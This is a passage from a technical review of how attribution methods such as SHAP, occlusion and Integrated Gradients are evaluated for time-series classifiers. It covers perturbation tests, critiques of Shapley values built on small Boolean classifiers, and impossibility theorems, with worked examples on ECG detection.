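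Redundant evidence is a further difficulty. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that when a model needs either of two inputs, the one that the test removes first will look useless. The degradation score copes with this better than one might expect, because it keeps the first input hidden while it removes the second. Take the OR classifier with spikes in segments A and B and none in C. The Shapley map of 0.4, 0.4, 0 gives these scores as the test hides one segment after another:

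| Segments hidden | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first (A, B, C) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest-ranked first (C, B, A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The degradation score is 0.8/3, or 0.27, the highest that any order of three segments can get here. Occlusion's blank map gives no order, so its score averages 0 when ties are broken at random. The test therefore detects occlusion's failure on duplicated evidence, but it can't detect a wrong division of credit, since a map of 0.7, 0.1, 0 puts the segments in an equally good order and also scores 0.27.

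### Networks trained on damaged series

Replacing points in a time series with zeros or noise can produce an input unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's score may then fall just because the input is unfamiliar, so the drop is poor evidence of how much the replaced points mattered.

One remedy is to remove the highest-ranked points from the training data too, and retrain the network. But if the original network used only one of two equally informative features, the retrained one can reach the same accuracy with the other, and the test will wrongly indicate that the first did not matter.

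In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained their networks with the same noise that the test uses, so the networks had learned to classify series containing it before the test. In each training batch, they replaced a random share of the series, up to 80 per cent, with noise in runs of one to seven time points. Papadeas and colleagues later used this test, called InterpretTime, to compare backgrounds.

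The first of its two measures uses the relative fall in score,

$$\tilde S=\frac{f(x)-f(\bar x)}{f(x)},$$

where $\bar x$ is the altered series. The researchers altered the points with positive attributions, highest first, and plotted the fall against the share of all time points altered. After the last such point, the curve continues to the end, so a method that causes a large fall with few points gets a large area. Call this area $A_{\text{top}}$, and let $A_{\text{bottom}}$ be the area when the lowest of the positive attributions go first. The second measure combines them:

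$$F=\frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}}+(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}.$$

Turbé and colleagues describe this as a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so even a perfect map scores only 0.5.

They explained three kinds of network on three datasets. The first was artificial, with classes that depended on the sum of two frequencies. The second, FordA, contains measurements from a car component, some taken when it had a fault. The third consisted of ECGs in which the networks had to detect right bundle branch block, a conduction fault on the right side of the heart. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for the ECGs.

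| Method | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random map | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine pairs of network and dataset. The exception is the convolutional network above, where DeepSHAP did clearly better. KernelSHAP came last in all nine pairs and fell below the random map in four, although Turbé and colleagues write that the highest-ranked points systematically caused a larger drop than random ones.

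Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, and here both used the average series as the background. The gap between first and last place must therefore come from the estimation, probably because KernelSHAP used far too few coalitions for thousands of separate time points. "SHAP" is too broad a label for this result, because an analyst who read that Shapley values ranked first and then ran KernelSHAP on single time points would get maps about as good as random ones.

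Turbé and colleagues also checked the size of the attributions. If a set of points holds 30 per cent of the positive attribution, altering them should cause 30 per cent of the fall caused by altering all the positive points. None of the methods met this standard, and the researchers conclude that the values rank time points but do not give each point's true share of the effect.

That is good advice for people reading attribution maps, but it is a poor reason to blame the methods, because even exact Shapley values fail the same check whenever parts of the input interact. In the earlier example with three segments, A gets half of the credit under both rules, but hiding it causes none of the fall under OR and all of it under AND.

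Training on damaged series does not remove every distortion either. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can leak information. If a map marks exactly the points of a widened QRS complex and the test replaces them with noise, the noise lasts as long as the complex did, and a network could learn to infer the duration from it. The approach also requires control over training, so it cannot be used to evaluate maps of a network already in use unless its owners are willing to train a new one.

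### When only one class responds

Baer and colleagues suspected that an average over a dataset could hide large differences between classes. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on four public datasets: FordA, the similar FordB, Wafer (from chip production) and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes while the others have two. The five attribution methods were occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For up to 300 test series per class, they altered the time points in steps of 2 per cent until half were changed.

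Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP had the highest degradation scores on average, and plain gradients often scored below zero. These averages hide a difference between classes on FordB, where the three better methods' scores were clearly positive for series in class 1 but clustered around zero for those in class 0.

To expose such cases, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average:

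$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\alpha\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\tfrac12\,\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr|.$$

The bars mark averages, over all series or over one class, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If one class averages 1 and the other 0, the overall average is 0.5. The penalty is also 0.5, so with α = 1 the adjusted score is 0. For more than two classes, Δ is half the average difference over all pairs of classes.

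With two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score is the average of the weaker class. That class contributed little in the published results for InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement. Each cell gives the overall average, then the adjusted score.

| Dataset | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 / −0.001 | 0.173 / 0.000 | 0.149 / 0.000 |
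| FordB | 0.103 / 0.015 | 0.091 / 0.013 | 0.081 / 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 / 0.016 | 0.079 / 0.009 | 0.050 / 0.036 |

For occlusion on FordA, one class must have averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0. Someone who tested only the second class would have concluded that the maps were worthless.

Baer and colleagues propose that this happens because the replacement value can itself resemble a class. Suppose a network has learned to associate flat stretches with class 0. Replacing points with zeros then pushes every series towards class 0. If a series is from class 1, its score falls quickly when the important points are replaced first. A series from class 0 keeps its high score whichever points are replaced first, so its degradation score is 0 however good the map is. Such associations are plausible because many of Le Nguyen and Ifrim's classifiers assigned a series of zeros to one class with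 near certainty.

The results with other constants fit this account. On FordA and FordB, replacing points with 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, while most of the negative constants gave negative scores. The account would also explain an earlier finding. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) tested 16 kinds of replacement, and on most datasets none of them changed the predicted class of more than 60 per cent of the series.

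The evidence is still indirect, and there may be a simpler explanation for data such as FordA, where one class has a fault and the other does not. A network may recognise the normal class by the absence of a fault, and hiding parts of a normal series can't create one. The network's insensitivity would then reflect how it classifies, rather than the choice of replacement value. Running each network on fully altered series and recording which class it chooses would help show how much of the insensitivity is due to the replacement value.

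The penalty does not distinguish between these explanations. It lowers a map's grade even if the map is right and the classifier doesn't respond in one class. A method that scores 0.05 in both classes would rank above one that scores 0.80 and 0.04, although the second is far better in one class and hardly worse in the other. Reporting the two class averages side by side would be more informative than combining them.

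### Two tests with opposite verdicts

In their second study, Baer and colleagues planted the signals themselves, so they could compare the degradation score with the known signals. Each of the eight datasets used one of the four shapes and varied either its height or its length between classes, with the higher or longer version always in class 1. They explained both networks with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not with SHAP.

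The precision–recall scores, which measure how well the maps located the planted shape, were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation scores were higher for class 0 in six. In at least five datasets, therefore, the class with the better maps depended on the test used.

The test set-up may account for part of this. The test altered as many points as the planted shape contained, so where the two classes had shapes of different lengths, it altered 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1. But the lengths differed in only four of the datasets, so something else must explain the result in at least two of the six that favoured class 0.

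The researchers also checked whether the series with the best-located maps in each class had the highest degradation scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The average correlation for each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, and both extremes came from sine waves.

Baer and colleagues conclude that a perturbation test does not reliably show whether a map has located the signal that distinguishes the classes. Their results support this for the three methods they tested, but whether it holds for SHAP is still unknown. The results do not show that the degradation score is the worse measure of faithfulness, because a faithful map can score badly on the answer key, as may have happened with the level shifts. Correlation at the level of individual series is also a demanding standard, because a test could be too noisy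 to tell which of two heartbeats has the better map and still rank two methods correctly over hundreds of heartbeats.

### Maps that resemble the test

Covert and colleagues showed how much a map's grade depends on whether the map and the test remove parts of the input in the same way. They used 25 methods to explain a network that classifies handwritten digits, combining five ways of removing pixels with five ways of summarising the results, and graded the maps on 100 digits. One way of removing pixels sets them to zero. Another approximates conditional replacement by using a second network, trained to reproduce the first one's outputs when pixels are missing.

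The table covers only the maps of Shapley values. It shows how much the network's error grew when the highest-ranked pixels were altered first, so a larger increase indicates a better map.

| Map made with | Test with zeros | Test with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Second network | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Each kind of map scores best on the test that removes pixels the same way the map does. Covert and colleagues also tried a test that seems neutral, using a new network trained on digits with missing pixels. The second kind of map scored higher on it, 3.7 to 0.7, because both the map and the test approximate conditional replacement.

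Even when the map and the test use the same replacement value, the test can favour SHAP or occlusion. With zeros in both, Shapley values scored 10.3 and occlusion 4.8. Covert and colleagues attribute the strong results for Shapley values to the test hiding feature sets of every size, as the Shapley formula does. A test that hid one part at a time and compared each fall in the classifier's output with the map would give occlusion a perfect score by definition.

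Other versions of the test also favour certain kinds of map. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compares altering single time points with altering a run of neighbouring points, and notes that the second favours maps that highlight whole stretches. Sarpong and Commey describe a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference input. Any method with the efficiency property passes this test trivially.

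The test can also be used to produce explanations. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) observes that a brute-force search could find the removal order with the best test result, and that this order would be a valid explanation, related to occlusion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for the test scores. A high score for such a map confirms that the optimisation worked, but is not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

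The ranking of methods can also turn over on time series. These are the average degradation scores for InceptionTime on Wafer in the first study by Baer and colleagues:

| Method | Zeros | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.278 | −0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.079 | −0.098 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.050 | 0.177 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.044 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradients | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Occlusion fell from first place to last. A mismatch between the replacement that occlusion itself uses and the noise may partly explain this, but the result also depends on the class. The adjusted score for occlusion with noise was −0.419, so one class accounts for nearly all of the negative result. On FordA and FordB, occlusion came first with both replacements.

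In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, on photographs divided into 25 segments, Shapley values scored higher when they used the same replacement method as the test, but matching did not decide the ranking. The test filled each gap using the surrounding pixels. Shapley values made with the same filling scored 0.47. Those made with a plain average, the worst replacement tried, still scored 0.40, ahead of an occlusion method that did match the test (0.33) and the best method that works backwards through the network (0.35). With only 25 segments, the researchers could also make sure that their estimates had converged, which KernelSHAP seldom does on thousands of time points.

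### Sensitivity as a fact about the classifier

Perturbation tests have a good defence against the charge of circularity. If a network's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when zeros replace 30 time points, that is a fact about the network, whichever method picked the points and whatever anyone thinks the network ought to use. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly treat these scores as evidence of what a model relies on, but not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality.

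The defence covers only the alteration used in the test, so it does not show that the same points would matter with another replacement. The Wafer results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The defence also does not justify calling one method more faithful than another when only one of them uses the same replacement as the test. Like an occlusion map, the test is limited as an explanation of how the classifier treats an intact trace.

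An attribution method may pass the test only because it resembles the replacement used, so researchers can repeat the test with several replacements. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) grades several methods, including Gradient SHAP, on a classifier that describes each stretch of a series by its mixture of learned concepts. The test replaces these mixtures with zeros, an even mixture, or the average mixture at that position in the training data, and it includes random and reversed orders as controls. If a method beats the random order under all three replacements, its success is unlikely to come from a resemblance to one of them. Baer and colleagues also recommend breaking the results down by class, which requires no further runs of the classifier.

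## Small classifiers on which Shapley values mislead

When a SHAP map does badly in a perturbation test, the cause may be the sampling, the background or the test itself. None of these can be the cause when a classifier has only a few yes-or-no inputs, because it is possible to list all its coalitions and compute the Shapley values as exact fractions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes such a classifier. Its exact Shapley values rank a feature that was unnecessary for the result above the three features that determined it. The same researchers published a journal article on the problem, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024).

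### A detector of isolated abnormal beats

The classifier has four unnamed features, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and otherwise it returns 0. In a medical example, the first feature could mark whether a recording is noisy (1) or clean (0), and the other three could mark whether each of three heartbeats is abnormal (1) or normal (0). The classifier would then detect exactly one abnormal beat in a clean recording. The input to explain is all zeros, which represents a clean recording of three normal beats, and the classifier returns 0 for it.

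Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance through sufficient sets. A set of features X is sufficient for the class of input x if fixing those features guarantees the class, whatever values the others take:

$$\text{for every input } y:\quad y_X=x_X\ \Rightarrow\ \text{class}(y)=\text{class}(x).$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

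In the example, the three normal beats are sufficient because the classifier returns 0 when no beat is abnormal, whether the recording is clean or noisy. They are also the only minimal sufficient set, because any beat left free could be abnormal, and the result could then be 1. The beats are therefore relevant and the noise flag is irrelevant.

The Shapley values use all 16 possible inputs, equally weighted, as the background. This makes the features independent, so interventional and conditional replacement give the same scores.

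| Beats visible | Score, flag hidden | Score, flag visible | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4 in the Shapley formula, so the flag's value is

$$\phi_{\text{flag}}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+0\right)=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx 0.17.$$

The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16. By symmetry, each beat gets a third of what remains after subtracting the noise flag's value, or −23/192 (about −0.12). Ranking the values by absolute size would put the noise flag first.

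Occlusion does better here. Hiding the flag leaves the score at 0, and hiding one beat raises it to 1/2, so the flag gets 0 and each beat gets −0.5. For any classifier that returns only a class, occlusion gives every irrelevant feature zero, because a feature that could change the class on its own would be relevant. However, occlusion can also give relevant features zero, as it does for both spikes under the OR rule.

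Shapley values can also miss a relevant feature. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva use a three-feature classifier that can be pictured as a switch between two electrodes. The classifier returns the reading of electrode A if the switch is on and that of electrode B if it is off. Suppose the switch is on and both electrodes show a spike. The switch and A together are a minimal sufficient set, so the switch is relevant. But revealing the switch raises the average score by 1/4 when only A is visible, lowers it by 1/4 when only B is visible, and leaves it unchanged when both or neither are visible. These changes cancel, so the switch's Shapley value is exactly 0.

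### How often it happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features, testing each one on all 16 possible inputs. The middle column shows the number of classifiers for which the problem occurs on at least one input. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Problem | Share of classifiers | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% | 75% |
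| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The last column is the relevant one for explaining a single prediction, and the worst failure is rare there. The count also weights every possible truth table equally, but training doesn't produce truth tables at random.

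In the detector's map, the noise flag has a positive value and the beats have negative ones, so a careful reader could see that the flag counted towards an alarm and the beats against it. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the sign is no guide to relevance. The third row contains cases where the sign cannot help, but they are only about a ninth of the inputs on which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

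The group has also responded to the objection that its examples are special cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such classifiers exist for any number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add cases with more than two classes and with features that take more than two values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models whose output cannot change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

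Approximating Shapley values introduces a separate problem. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to small decision trees, and the two feature rankings agreed completely on only 113 inputs.

### Two different questions

The best reply to the detector example is that its Shapley values are right. They divide the difference between this recording's score, 0, and the average score, 3/16. Someone who knows nothing about a recording should expect a score of 3/16, and on learning that it is clean should expect 3/8. The flag therefore carries information about the score, and its Shapley value of 0.17 measures how much, averaged over what else one might already know. No Shapley axiom addresses whether the class needs the flag. The null-player axiom does not apply, because the flag changes the value of seven of the eight coalitions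 it can join.

This reply justifies the mathematics but not the way people often describe it. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. A doctor who relied on that statement would see the noise flag ranked first and check the signal quality, even though the classifier would have given the same result for a noisy recording.

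Once a user has said whether they want to know what moved the score from the average or what guarantees the class, only one of the two rankings answers their question. Cases like this one are therefore an exception to what Sarpong and Commey argue, which is that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### Changing the game

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. A year later the group had moved the blame. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the game. A coalition is now worth 1 if it is sufficient for the class and 0 if it isn't:

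$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the class,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They prove that a feature's value in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the detector, a coalition has value 1 only if it contains all three beats, so each beat is given equal credit.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Value in the new game |
|---|---|---|
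| Detector: noise flag | 0.17 | 0 |
| Detector: each beat | −0.12 | 0.33 |
| Switch | 0 | 0.17 |
| Electrode A, in use | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Electrode B, not in use | 0.125 | 0.17 |

The new game fixes both failures, but it does not distinguish OR from AND. For a series with spikes in A and B, each spike gets 1/2 under either rule. This follows from a more general result by Létoffé and colleagues, who prove that Shapley values stay the same if a coalition earns 1 for being able to overturn the class instead of for guaranteeing it. Under OR, either spike guarantees the class and overturning it takes both, whereas under AND, guaranteeing the class takes both and either spike can overturn it.

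The game also does not count changes in the score that leave the class the same. For models that predict a quantity, the user has to choose how large a change must be to count.

The new values are also NP-hard to compute, even for a family of Boolean circuits on which a fast algorithm computes ordinary Shapley values exactly. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a substitute that needs less computation. They applied ordinary SHAP to a modified model that returns 1 when the predicted class matches that of the input being explained and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, SHAP on the original models ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the substitute never did. But a classifier that already returns 0 or 1 either stays the same under this change or has its two outputs swapped, so the detector's noise flag would still rank first,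 with the signs reversed.

Work since then has mostly built on the new game. *The Explanation Game* (2025) estimates its values from samples and finds essentially no correlation between the resulting rankings and SHAP's. This confirms that the two games measure different things, but it can't show which one a user needs. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) brings in adversarial examples, small changes to an input that alter the result. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value as a remedy. An overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), still describes ordinary SHAP scores as provably lacking in rigour. None of these papers defends the ordinary game as a measure of relevance,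 and the best defence is still that it was never meant to measure relevance.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, a user who sees a SHAP value of 0.2 for a patient's heart rate might want to know whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same if the heart rate went up a little.

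Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the background lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

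Suppose the user wants to tell models with one local behaviour, such as a rising score, from models with another, such as a falling score. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first kind and specificity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the attribution,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

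Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0.

The proof works by changing the model's output for inputs the user isn't asking about. For example, suppose a model's only input is heart rate, the patient's heart rate is 80 beats per minute, and the background consists of two people at 60 and 100. The user asks about changes of up to 5 beats per minute. The table gives the scores of four possible models, and scores between the columns are linearly interpolated.

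| Model | 60 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 100 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 80 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Falling near 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Flat near 80 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rising near 80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The SHAP value is the patient's score minus the average of the scores at 60 and 100. The first three models have the same SHAP value even though they behave differently near 80, and the first and last have different values even though they behave identically there. Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution, so the attribution alone cannot tell us how a model behaves locally.

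Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. But with a single feature and the same background, occlusion gives the same values as SHAP, and it fails on the four models just as SHAP does.

The theorem concerns what a user cannot learn from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

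This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but SHAP may still be informative about the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for models of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

### The questions covered and the experiments

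The theorem applies to two common uses of attribution. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. In checking for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output responds at all to something that shouldn't affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A value near zero is not enough to support that conclusion, although the theorem doesn't prove it wrong.

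It does not apply to other questions. SHAP still correctly divides the total difference from the background according to its own rules. If the model is known to be linear, an attribution also gives the coefficient. For very small changes, the gradient reliably measures sensitivity.

To test whether the methods do better on trained networks than in the worst case, the researchers used five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test examples, and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

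The recourse experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. It used a rule that predicted raising a feature would help whenever the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. In a linear model, a feature that helps when raised has a negative SHAP value for anyone below its average, so the rule is wrong for them even though SHAP describes the model perfectly. Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average would fix this by recovering the coefficient. The same flaw may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as its baseline than with the average, since no value lies below the minimum. The theorem still holds, because it covers every rule that uses the attribution, including rules that make this correction.

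Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, one can draw random values from that range and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n runs detect a change of size ε within a range δ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

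With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. Occlusion is a direct query of this kind for one specific change.

### What people want from an explanation

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already questioned whether the axioms are suited to explaining predictions. They mainly criticize additivity. This axiom is needed to make the Shapley value the only rule that satisfies the axioms, but the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to understand one prediction. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

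One example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. Hiding any feature makes the expected product zero, so only the full set of features has a nonzero value, and Shapley values divide the score equally among them. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though adding 1 to the first input would raise the score by 0.1 and adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

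Another of their examples has a single input, x, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average score over the population is 0, so a person with x = 1, who scores 2, has a Shapley value of 2. This is the maximum score, so a higher x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Shapley values fit that form, since they answer "Why f(x) rather than the average?" But the average may be a score that no real case has. People also prefer to cite necessary causes. Suppose beetles grow long wings only at a certain temperature and with at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people name the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider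 this at odds with splitting the credit. But if the comparison is a beetle with none of the three factors, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first.

Their evidence from practice is harder to rebut. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Participants in Lundberg and Lee's experiment divided credit much as the Shapley formula does, but the two cited studies concern how people use the credit once it has been assigned.

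The axioms therefore justify the Shapley formula only as a way of dividing a total among features. Using the result to decide which features the class depended on, or what would happen if one of them changed, requires separate evidence.

### What carries over to time series

The detector's Shapley calculation applies to any time series whose segments are the players and whose coalitions have the same scores, but the definition of relevance is harder to transfer. If the hidden time points can take any voltage, a single absurd value may change the class a network predicts, and then nearly every time point is relevant. The definition is useful only if the replacement values are limited.

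A set of background series can be used to test whether a coalition is sufficient for the predicted class. The exact Shapley formula requires the classifier's output for every coalition, with the rest of the series filled in from each background series. An analyst could use the same outputs to find the coalitions that always keep the predicted class, and so compute the values of both games without running the classifier again. "Sufficient" would then mean sufficient against those background series, which is a much weaker guarantee than Létoffé and colleagues intend.

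The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers neural networks that classify time series, and they extend it from single features to groups, which would include segments. If the background is a flat line at zero, the theorem does not apply at time points where the voltage is already close to zero, because the background then lies inside the range of changes in question and the second part of the first assumption fails. The theorem as stated does not cover tree ensembles, because their output moves in steps instead of along straight lines. One could still build similar pairs of models by changing the scores of leaves that no input in the patient's neighbourhood reaches.

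Nobody has yet shown how often trained time-series classifiers produce misleading rankings of this kind. The published counts are for Boolean functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and on images, with single pixels as features.

A newer theorem is closer to the conditions in time series, where neighbouring measurements nearly duplicate each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it puts every pair in order. If two equally good models rely on different members of a pair, a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and one that leaves the pair tied is incomplete. The theorem concerns retraining, so it is no objection to a map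 of one particular network. However, a hospital that retrains its ECG classifier every year should expect the order of neighbouring time points to change, even if the new classifier is equally accurate.
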